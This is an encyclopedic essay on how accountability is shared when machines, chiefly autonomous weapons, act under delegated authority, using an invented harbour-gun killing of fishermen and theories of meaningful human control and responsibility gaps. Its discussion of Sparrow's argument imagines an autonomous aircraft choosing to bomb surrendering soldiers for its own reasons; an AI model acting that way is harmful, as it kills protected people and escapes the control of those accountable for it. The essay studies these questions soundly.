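# Responsibility Matched to Control: Sharing Accountability for Delegated Machine Action

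## Delegated machine action and the people behind it

Delegated machine action is action that a machine selects and carries out under a task or authority that a human gave it, without a human decision at that moment. Examples include a naval gun that fires on an incoming missile by itself, a driverless car that brakes for a pedestrian, and a software agent that places an order. Most of the literature is about weapons. When such an action does harm, no person chose it at the time, so responsibility has to be traced through earlier decisions, usually many of them. One proposal is that each contributor, from the first design decision to the last chance to intervene, should answer in proportion to their control, meaning their power to make an outcome happen, prevent it or change it.

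### A boat in the harbour

In an invented case, a navy guards a commercial harbour with a gun that uses radar and cameras. The enemy has been attacking ships with uncrewed speedboats full of explosives, many of them converted civilian boats, and the gun is there to stop them. In manual mode, a sailor approves each shot. In automatic mode, the system finds, selects and fires on targets by itself, but a sailor on watch can press a stop button.

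One evening, after an intelligence warning, the base commander orders automatic mode and extends the firing area beyond the zone that the port has closed to civilian traffic. Heavy rain sets in, and a fishing boat with a dead transponder (the radio beacon that identifies a vessel) runs for shelter, crossing the extended area at speed. The system classifies it as an attack boat, shows a warning, and fires nine seconds later, killing two people. The operator, who was watching three screens, had not pressed the button.

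The operator is closest to the deaths and easiest to name, but other people had influenced that shot for years, throughout the system's lifecycle.

| Stage | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Defence ministry | Asked for an automatic mode, because a fast boat may leave no time to approve each shot |
| Design | Manufacturer's engineers | Wrote the target description: small, fast, heading inward, no transponder signal |
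| Data collection | The navy, which owned the recordings | Supplied many images of attack boats, few of local fishing boats and almost none in rain |
| Training | Manufacturer's engineers | Tuned the classifier to prefer false alarms to missed attacks |
| Testing | Manufacturer's test team | Tested in clear weather and reported that performance in heavy rain was unknown |
| Purchase | Defence ministry | Accepted the system after a legal review, on condition that automatic mode run only in a closed zone |
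| Deployment | The navy | Put the closed-zone condition in the commander's standing orders but left out the warning about rain |
| Use | Commander | Ordered automatic mode and extended the firing area |
| Use | Operator | Heard on the harbour radio, forty minutes earlier, that fishing boats were coming in early, and told no one; no procedure asked for it |
| Updating | Manufacturer and navy | The manufacturer had released a software update for bad weather, which the navy had put off installing |
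| Retirement | Defence ministry | Has yet to decide whether to withdraw the system |

Six kinds of actor were involved in this. Designers, including testers, turn a purpose into a working system. Data owners hold, choose or label the recordings from which a system learns. Commanders decide where and when to use it and within what limits, and operators run it or watch over it. Organisations, here the manufacturer and the navy, set the budgets, deadlines and procedures under which all these people work. States order weapons, review their legality and make the law. The categories overlap, since the navy is both a data owner and an organisation, and the ministry is part of the state. Not every case involves all six. A driverless taxi has no commander, although somebody at the company decides which streets it may use and in what weather.

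Governments have begun to treat this whole span as relevant. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, calls for states to review a weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations, reduce bias in its data sets and train its users. It also calls for a new review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets. Most of these items are worded with "should", which makes them closer to recommendations than requirements. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, and that text includes measures on the lifecycle and on accountability.

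### What counts as delegation

A gun that fires a salute at noon with nobody at the trigger follows a fixed script. A person has already settled what it will do, when, and in which direction, and nothing that happens in the harbour changes that, so it is not a case of delegated machine action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes autonomous systems as working through interaction with their environment (ICRC, 2019). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains what this means for weapons. Once a person has switched the weapon on, it strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as a shape, a speed or a radar signature. The user does not choose the particular object, and probably will not know which one it will be, or exactly when and where the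 strike will happen.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends little on its sophistication. A landmine follows one fixed rule, but the ICRC still considers it a rudimentary autonomous weapon because its victim depends on who comes along.

The ICRC leaves decision-support tools, which only advise, out of its analysis of autonomous weapons. In manual mode, for example, the harbour system marks a boat as hostile and recommends a shot, and a sailor then fires or holds fire. This distinction can be less clear in practice, because a sailor with a few seconds to respond and a screen that reads "hostile" may do little more than confirm the recommendation. This is one reason why theories of control require more than having a person fire the weapon.

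The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made two clarifications that help with harder cases. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, he explains that the group describes autonomous weapons by their capabilities, not by their design purpose or primary function. On that reading, the harbour gun is an autonomous weapon even on days when a sailor approves every shot, though whether a given shot is a delegated machine action depends on the mode. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as one particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to engage. A commander who singles out five approaching boats has chosen the targets, but if the commander authorises fire on "small, fast boats heading inward", the system chooses from whatever fits that description, which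 included the fishing boat.

Autonomy belongs to particular functions of a machine, so a single scale from manual to autonomous is a poor way to rank machines. Either a person or the machine could perform each of the harbour system's functions: searching, tracking, classifying, selecting, firing and ceasing fire. For the ICRC, autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous in the relevant sense. A cruise missile may steer itself across hundreds of kilometres to a building that an officer picked, whereas a mine, which cannot move and does far less by itself, strikes a target that nobody picked. A single grade of autonomy for the harbour gun would therefore be of little use in working out who controlled what. The engineers had great influence over how it classified boats but none over the size of the firing area that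 evening.

### Four senses of responsibility

Arguments about who was responsible often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsible". In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O": causal, role, legal and moral.

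Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test for it, short for Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and if the set would not have been enough without it. In the harbour, the boat's course, its dead transponder, the classifier's error, automatic mode, the wider firing area and the operator's inaction were together enough to produce the shot. Without the wider area, the rest would not have been enough, so the commander's order was a cause. The test also finds causes that would be missed by asking only whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a radar rule and the camera classifier had each been enough alone to release the gun. Both are causes under the NESS test, even though removing only one would not have prevented the shot, because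 each belongs to its own sufficient set. The test does not measure how much each cause contributed, and both the rain and the commander's order qualify.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. The operator's duty to stop a wrongful shot is clear enough, but it is hardly achievable in nine seconds across three screens, and whoever designed the job can be criticized for that.

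Legal liability exposes someone to punishment or a duty to pay compensation. A crime normally requires both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence, the usual route to compensation in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. Product liability can be strict, meaning that a defect may suffice without proof of fault. Leaving aside any wartime immunities, a prosecutor in the harbour case would look first at the commander, who had the closed-zone condition in standing orders. The family's lawyer might well prefer to sue the manufacturer. Because ease of proof matters a good deal, liability can fall on a party for reasons that have little to do with how much control it had.

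This framework distinguishes two kinds of moral responsibility. An outcome is attributable to someone who was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To be morally accountable, and so deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a more general standard of care. Accountability in the wider sense also includes having to explain oneself to people who can judge and impose consequences, such as a board of inquiry. The commander seems to meet all of these conditions for the firing area, because the order was a free choice and civilian boats were foreseeable outside the closed zone. It is less clear whether the commander meets them for the rain, since the navy never passed on the testers' warning. The testers knew about the gap and reported it, so it is hard to see what standard they failed to meet,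 even if their approval was one of the causes.

Porter and colleagues try the method on a fictional crewless cargo ship. A remote operator sees a collision coming, but the radio link fails before the operator can act, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Its cameras are badly maintained and crusted with salt, so the software fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The failure to send a steering command is not morally attributable to the operator, because the link was down. But the operator might have been able to warn the other ship, and failing to do so is a separate occurrence for which the operator may be to blame.

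The same separation helps in the harbour case. The operator did not press the button in nine seconds and said nothing for forty minutes about the returning fishing boats, and had far more control over the second omission. No procedure required the operator to report the radio message, so any blame for the silence would have to rest on a general standard of care. Some of that blame may belong to the people who wrote the procedures.

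Role-responsibility concerns the duties people have before anything has gone wrong, while liability and moral responsibility, as the framework uses them, concern what has already happened. Duties assigned beforehand supply much of the standard for judgement afterwards. The senses of responsibility are also more loosely connected than everyday talk suggests. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for either liability or moral attributability.

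In this scheme, the machine is only a cause and the holder of a task. No legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, and most philosophers deny that they are moral agents. Some cite the lack of sentience or consciousness, and others the lack of understanding or of a capacity to act for their own reasons. Porter and colleagues base their case on voluntariness, because such systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". That argument assumes a view of choice that some philosophers would dispute for humans too, but AI systems' lack of legal personhood does not depend on it. Companies, by contrast, are legal persons, and they act through people who can choose. If the machine cannot answer for what it does and no human can fairly answer for it either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

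### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets many of the duties of commanders, operators and states. The GGE on LAWS draft states that this law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". Four of the law's rules matter most for delegated action.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A related rule forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct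 military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Proportionality in particular depends on what was foreseeable at the time of the decision, so a civilian death does not by itself prove a breach.

No treaty yet regulates autonomous weapons as such. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding one. For now the general rules apply, but they fit awkwardly because they require judgement about a particular attack, and the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the particulars.

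The ICRC answers that the attack begins when a human activates the system. On that view, commanders must make sure beforehand that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this point. Its main argument is that humans must make the legal assessment and can only make it before activation. This is true of a mine, but less so of a gun with a stop button, because an operator with time to understand what is happening can still cancel a strike. In the harbour case, nine seconds in the rain gave the operator little chance to do that, so nearly all of the assessment had to be part of the decision to order automatic mode in an area open to civilian boats.

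The order also departed from ordinary practice. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. These targets are military objectives by nature, so their status changes little between activation and strike, and they rarely resemble anything civilian. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objects that the experts' draft had dropped an earlier restriction to targets of this type, and asks for its return. Converted speedboats are a much harder case, closer to another of the ICRC's examples, utility trucks taken over by soldiers. A weapon that looks for the truck's shape may find a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

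## What it means to control a machine's action

Nobody in the harbour decided to fire on the fishing boat. If somebody nevertheless controlled the shot, control must cover more than choosing a particular outcome and bringing it about. Philosophers' accounts of control over machines mostly come from the older question of how much control a person needs over an ordinary action to deserve praise or blame for it.

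### Control and knowledge

The traditional answer goes back to Aristotle, who held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily. An action is voluntary if it originates in the agent, so that doing it or not is up to them, and if they are aware of what they are doing or bringing about. Philosophers now call these the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition.

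People can meet either condition in part. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, speaks of an "adequate degree" of control, and a person can easily have some control but less than that. A sailor may have ten seconds for a decision that takes a minute, or may hold only one of several keys that together release a gun. Philosophers also disagree about how much knowledge responsibility requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* covers candidates ranging from awareness that one's conduct is wrong, all things considered, to the mere capacity to notice what makes it wrong. Nobody had told the harbour commander about the missing tests in heavy rain. If blame requires actual awareness, that ignorance is an excuse. If the capacity for awareness is enough, it matters whether a call to the manufacturer would have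 revealed the gap, and it probably would have.

### Guidance control and regulative control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if they can bring something about and could bring about something else instead. A person has guidance control if the action comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism, meaning a decision process that belongs to them and would respond to good reasons for acting differently, even if they could not have brought about anything else.

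Suppose a sailor in manual mode studies a boat, judges it hostile and approves the shot. The sailor doesn't know that the firing circuit has a fault, and that the gun would have fired a second later whatever the sailor did. The sailor therefore has no regulative control over whether the gun fires. But the fault does not cause the shot. The gun fires because the sailor judges the boat hostile, and the sailor would have judged differently if the boat had been flying a white flag. Fischer and Ravizza hold that this kind of guidance control is enough for moral responsibility.

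Failures to act are harder to judge. In an example from *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, John sees a child in the sea, decides not to attempt a rescue and walks on. The child drowns one second later, so John could not have saved it. He may well be to blame for deciding not to try, but it seems wrong to blame him for failing to save the child. An operator is in John's position if he sees the warning and callously lets the gun fire, when the stop button would have worked too late anyway. So for people whose job is to intervene, the power to change the outcome matters a good deal, and control in that sense is closer to regulative control than to guidance.

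### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) nevertheless base the best-known account of control over machines, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, on guidance control. They chose Fischer and Ravizza's theory partly because it does not tie responsibility to a special human power that escapes ordinary causes. If responsibility did depend on such a power, handing any decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it at once.

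Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions on the mechanism behind an action. First, it must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that a person acting from it would recognise and act on strong reasons in a fairly broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who cannot go out, even on seeing that someone in the street needs help, fails this condition. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which means that they have taken responsibility for it by seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Unlike a victim of brainwashing, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the result, because they knowingly relied on the coin.

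Fischer and Ravizza mainly considered processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the mechanism to include the machine, its interface and the people around it, so the harbour gun becomes part of the process through which the navy acts.

They then restate responsiveness to reasons as "tracking", a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have followed the truth either way. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target. A system tracks P if it satisfies two conditionals:

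- If P were true, the system would report that children are present.
- If P were false, the system would not report that children are present.

The system's behaviour would also differ accordingly if the relevant people had different moral reasons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls the two halves world-tracking and reason-tracking. Neither has to be perfect, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect people to set a reliability threshold for each purpose.

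A good test score does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. Someone then found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The harbour gun's tests in clear weather did not rule out that it, too, was detecting something that merely tended to accompany attack boats.

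The ownership requirement becomes "tracing". In ethics, tracing explains why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash despite having had little control at the wheel, because the driver chose to drink knowing they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea across several people and machines. A pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves no way to do the right thing may be responsible for not having checked the system beforehand. If its designers made such a check impossible, responsibility traces back to them instead. The condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

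Tracing requires a single person to have both kinds of understanding, so a system can satisfy tracking but fail tracing. Suppose a better classifier had made the harbour gun hold fire for every civilian boat in any weather. The gun's engineers know its remaining limits but regard its use as the navy's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility for its use but overestimates what it can do. However well the gun behaves, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this division of understanding as a responsibility gap.

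Tracing can also be satisfied when tracking is not. A commander may know that a gun cannot recognise fishing boats, accept the blame in advance and switch it on, hoping none will appear. This satisfies tracing, but tracking fails because the gun does not respond to the commander's wish to spare the fishermen. If the commander has no such wish and uses the gun for a deliberately unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that both conditions are met, since the gun now serves the commander's (bad) reasons. They accept this result. On their account, meaningful human control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it, and the culprit in such a case is at least easy to identify.

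Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system should track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, and not merely whatever motivates its user. He recognises that this creates a difficulty under some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism. If a reason to prevent harm is a reason for everybody, a system that tracks it does not thereby track any one person's reasons, so tracking cannot settle who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the relevant reasons depend on people's roles. A supervisor, for example, has duties to her own students that a stranger lacks. This reply works well for duties of that kind but helps less in the harbour case, where the engineers, the commander and the operator all had roles that gave them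 reason to spare fishermen, so tracking alone would not pick out any of them.

### What falls short of control

A person can cause an outcome, even through an intention, without controlling it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, draws this conclusion from what philosophers call deviant causal chains. In one such case, a sailor decides to fire and is so shaken by the decision that a trembling hand slips onto the trigger. The sailor's intention caused the shot, but the sailor had no control over it.

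Influence is weaker than control in another way. The officer who sent the intelligence warning influenced the commander, who might not have given the order without it but was free to disregard it or to order manual mode. Prediction gives even less control, since the test team might have forecast trouble in the rain and still had no say over the gun that evening. A person can control a process without predicting each step, provided that its limits hold, but can hardly do so with no idea what their orders will lead to.

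The operator had the authority to stop the gun but very little ability to do so in time, while a hacker who broke into the system would have the ability without the authority. When an organisation gives someone a supervisor's title and a button but neither the time nor the information to use it well, that person supervises in name only. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

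Even a machine that obeys every command may leave its user with too little control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, discuss the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla whose driver had switched on Autopilot. The car's sensors missed a lorry crossing the road, and the driver did not brake. The car would have stopped had he braked in time, so it was responsive to his immediate intentions, but not to his wider intention of arriving safely. They suggest that a better design might have registered that he was ignoring its warnings, slowed down and pulled over. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly argues that returning direct, operational control to drivers may not give them the kind of control that grounds moral responsibility.

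### A shell, a missile, a dog and a weapon that learns

An artillery crew cannot redirect or recall a shell after firing it, even if a child runs into the impact area. Yet few people would deny that the crew, and the officer who supplied the coordinates, control where it lands. They chose the place and time, they know roughly how far shells stray, and the flight is usually too short for much to change. They exercise all of their control before the shot, and that control is substantial because little about where the shell lands remains undetermined after firing.

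A homing missile leaves more undetermined at launch. In the simplest case, a person picks the target and the seeker steers towards it, so the shooter can hit a moving target that a shell would miss. But a heat-seeking missile follows heat as a stand-in for the target. A flare may draw it off, or it may fly on towards a pilot who is trying to surrender. The shooter controls what the missile hits only while the heat leads to the intended target, much as the wolf classifier, which relied on snow in the background, worked only while wolves appeared with snow.

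Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* compares a person's relationship with an autonomous weapon to an owner's relationship with a dog. A dog acts for itself, but its owner is still accountable if it bites someone. Principles into Practice's *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training card for British defence teams working on AI, develops the comparison. A handler can control a dog with a leash, which can be lengthened or shortened as circumstances change, or with a walled exercise area, which limits where the dog can do harm. The card also gives the example of someone looking after a new neighbour's dog with only a note about its meals and favourite toy. If the dog attacks a postman, the sitter is accountable, but so is the neighbour, who failed to mention that it dislikes postmen.

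This example shows well how control can be real without being continuous, and how it depends on what one person tells another. The card also claims that accountability is never in doubt with dogs, which seems hasty. Someone will have to answer for the bite, but a sitter who had no way of knowing about the postmen may answer for it without deserving blame. People have also lived with dogs long enough to know roughly how they misbehave, whereas few handlers would think to guard against an image classifier mistaking a background for an animal.

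A weapon that keeps learning in the field makes this problem more acute. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026), the researcher Ayeza Areej distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data before use, from continual-learning systems, which keep updating during use. Developers can test and certify a static system, but a continual-learning weapon may stop behaving like the version that passed its tests. Areej adds that an enemy can use camouflage or deception to distort what the weapon learns. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this comes close to manipulation, because the enemy begins to shape, for its own purposes, a mechanism that the commander is supposed to own.

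One could still trace the result to whoever allowed the weapon to learn in the field, as one traces a crash to the decision to drink. But the drinker knows well how alcohol affects driving, while the official who approves continual learning may know only that the weapon will change. Knowing that is enough to make the approval reckless in some settings, such as a harbour full of civilian boats, but it is weak grounds for saying that anyone controlled what the weapon later did.

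### Control at the moment and control beforehand

Some critics of autonomous weapons, among them Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others locate control in the decision to deploy, as Johannes Himmelreich does for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report Roorda's argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures are sufficient. On this argument, commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and commanders who ignore them are plainly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close to the action in space or time, but they doubt that procedures alone can secure it. Commanders would have to judge, for example, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether their staff could switch the weapon off in time, and they may not be trained to make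 these judgments even if they are ordered to.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain how earlier control works by arranging reasons on a "proximity scale". Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, such as an intention to brake or turn. Distal reasons are broader and usually earlier: plans, and beyond them the norms and values of a society. Only relative distance matters. Someone on Earth can steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater although the command arrives about fourteen minutes late, provided the vehicle responds to it faithfully. (Whether the crater is still the right thing to avoid is another matter, and in a harbour fourteen minutes would be far too long.)

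People can also gain control beforehand by changing a machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to cope safely with cyclists may remain under meaningful human control if it runs in lanes cyclists cannot enter. The port's closed zone served the same purpose. If a gun confuses fishing boats with attack boats, the flaw matters much less where there are no fishing boats. The commander gave up that protection by extending the firing area.

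Baum and colleagues argue that much of the control over a software agent has to be exercised before it acts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she gains little by delegating. If she only reviews overall patterns afterwards, she may find that the agent has turned away students all week, even though each refusal was reasonable on its own because students tend to ask at short notice. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The agenda gives her control only if some mechanism makes the agent's behaviour change when the agenda changes.

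The harbour gun could have used one of those hand-back conditions, a switch to manual mode in heavy rain. The cycle of inspection and revision suits the gun less well. A research leader can apologise to her students and correct the instructions, but correcting the gun after its first wrong shot would not help the people in the boat. When errors are irreversible, far more of the work has to go into testing the system and setting limits before it is used.

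Some military writers would replace the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes this partly to ease the tension between controlling a machine and benefiting from its autonomy, but it defines control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wider definition, much of what a commander does before the machine acts already counts as control, so the disagreement is at least partly about terminology.

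### Are tracking and tracing too vague?

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy than a specific theory that can be put into practice, and find wide agreement on the ideal but little on how to apply it. The literature on AI in health is similar. In the review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, 59 passages endorse the idea as a guiding principle, 6 criticise it and 103 take no position. Some of the scepticism concerns the idea's vagueness, which may also help explain why so few people object to it.

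Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), who favour the account, make the same complaint in *Meaningful human control*. They ask how designers are to identify the relevant human in a given situation, and how a machine could recognise a moral reason. They propose four properties that a team can work on. The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can. For the harbour gun, this domain would exclude waters where civilians sail, even if the cameras worked there. The people and the machine should have compatible representations of the situation and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Explicit links should connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility.

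These properties are easier to use than the original conditions, but someone must still make the hardest choices. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that more precise wording would not remove these choices, because reasons often fail to favour one option. He imagines software that advises an officer on how to deal with a mutiny, where justice, deterrence and reconciliation conflict. Calculating an answer by giving each consideration a number would require inventing a common unit. He makes the same objection to the proximity scale if it is meant to weigh reasons against each other. The problem also affects tracing, since a doctor cannot properly justify a machine's choice between two transplant patients by citing one point in favour of the chosen patient.

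Kozlovski suggests, among other possibilities, that systems detect such cases and pass them to a human, or that designers find a way to build in a commitment to one option. A gun with only nine seconds to respond can seldom pass the decision to a human. The engineers who tuned the harbour classifier to favour false alarms over missed attacks had in effect made a commitment, accepting more risk to fishermen to reduce the risk to ships. It is fair to ask whether they knew this and whether the choice was theirs to make.

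Whether anyone can measure meaningful human control is a separate question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, cites a study that applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The method showed where expectations differed from reality, but the researchers had to adapt it to the case, and it produced no compliance score. This makes it much more useful to a designer looking for faults than to a regulator who needs a pass mark.

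In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) worked toward a way to measure control. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with an automated steering system that, without warning, steered toward a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the system steered together through forces on the wheel. In the other, the driver took over completely by pushing hard enough. Drivers reacted sooner when steering was shared. The more their steering conflicted with the system's, the less they felt that the car understood them, which fits the idea of tracking. But drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report having more control, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The sample was small and young, and the researchers treat the results only as preliminary evidence for their method. Still, the finding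 is a reason to test whether supervisors can act in time rather than rely on their sense of being in control.

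## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

If control comes in degrees, then for some harms each person involved may have had too little control to deserve blame. In the 2000s, the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued that this would happen regularly once machines learned and chose for themselves. Matthias wrote about learning machines in general and Sparrow about weapons. Much of the later work on responsibility gaps is a reply to them.

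### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine behaves in normal use, and an operator who knows this can decide what to do with it, so control and responsibility pass to the operator. If someone burns down their house with a candle, the fault is theirs, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, since no user could expect that. Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement:

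1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines go on learning during use, so their manufacturers and operators cannot sufficiently predict or control what they do.
3. Nobody else has enough control over these machines either.
4. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of what they do.
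5. Society cannot do without such machines.
6. So society faces a growing class of harms for which nobody is responsible, and morality and law must find a way to deal with them.

One of his examples is an office tower's lifts, which run on software that learns from passenger traffic. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the software's settings have changed since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted the delay. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, because the software learns by trial and error in the building itself and has to make some errors to improve. Inspection would not have helped much, because a neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly.

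The second premise is true of individual actions, but people can control a machine without predicting each thing it does. The lift engineers could have added a fixed rule that sends a car to any floor where someone has waited five minutes. They still could not have predicted what the lifts would do on a given morning, but this harm would have been much less likely.

Matthias considers a related reply, that developers can predict performance statistically, and dismisses it in a note because a good average does not rule out errors. That is true, but people often answer for risks they impose without knowing who will suffer. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he calls this a different point. This responsibility is different from responsibility for that one delay, but it may matter most.

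The problem can also arise without machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce harms with no clear culprit. Matthias argues that society cannot do without these machines, citing planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. That claim is much less obvious for weapons, which a state can decline to use, and Sparrow concludes that states should decline.

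### Sparrow on weapons that choose

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There was no targeting error. The machine acted for reasons, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners or to frighten other enemy troops. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument, which Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement of the problem, goes as follows:

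1. It is permissible to use a type of weapon in war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for deaths that a truly autonomous weapon chooses to cause.
3. The commander who sent it cannot fairly answer for them.
4. The machine cannot answer for them.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. Killing people when nobody accepts responsibility for their deaths treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues on practical grounds that courts cannot enforce the laws of war if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents happen, so his condition excludes a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties.

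The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but Sparrow gives them two defences if they were not. First, they may have told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on that risk. Second, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

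The commander is a more natural candidate, because commanders already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow agrees that the commander would be responsible if autonomous weapons were merely unpredictable, but he thinks choosing a target differs from going astray. The commander's orders influence a truly autonomous machine without determining what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for its choices.

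The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that anything morally responsible must be punishable, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that moves other people. For a machine to qualify, people would have to feel that it had been seriously wronged if a court punished it by mistake. Such a machine would be a moral person and itself a soldier, so sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

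Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be fully responsible. Using such a weapon is therefore unjust either to the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the commander, if the commander has to answer for all of them.

### How well Sparrow's premises hold up

The premise about commanders depends on what "autonomous" means, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which a machine could choose otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. He also says that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go awry. The harbour gun compares sensor readings with a description, so by his account its commander is in the same position as an artillery officer. His argument applies to a machine that has its own ends but is not a moral agent.

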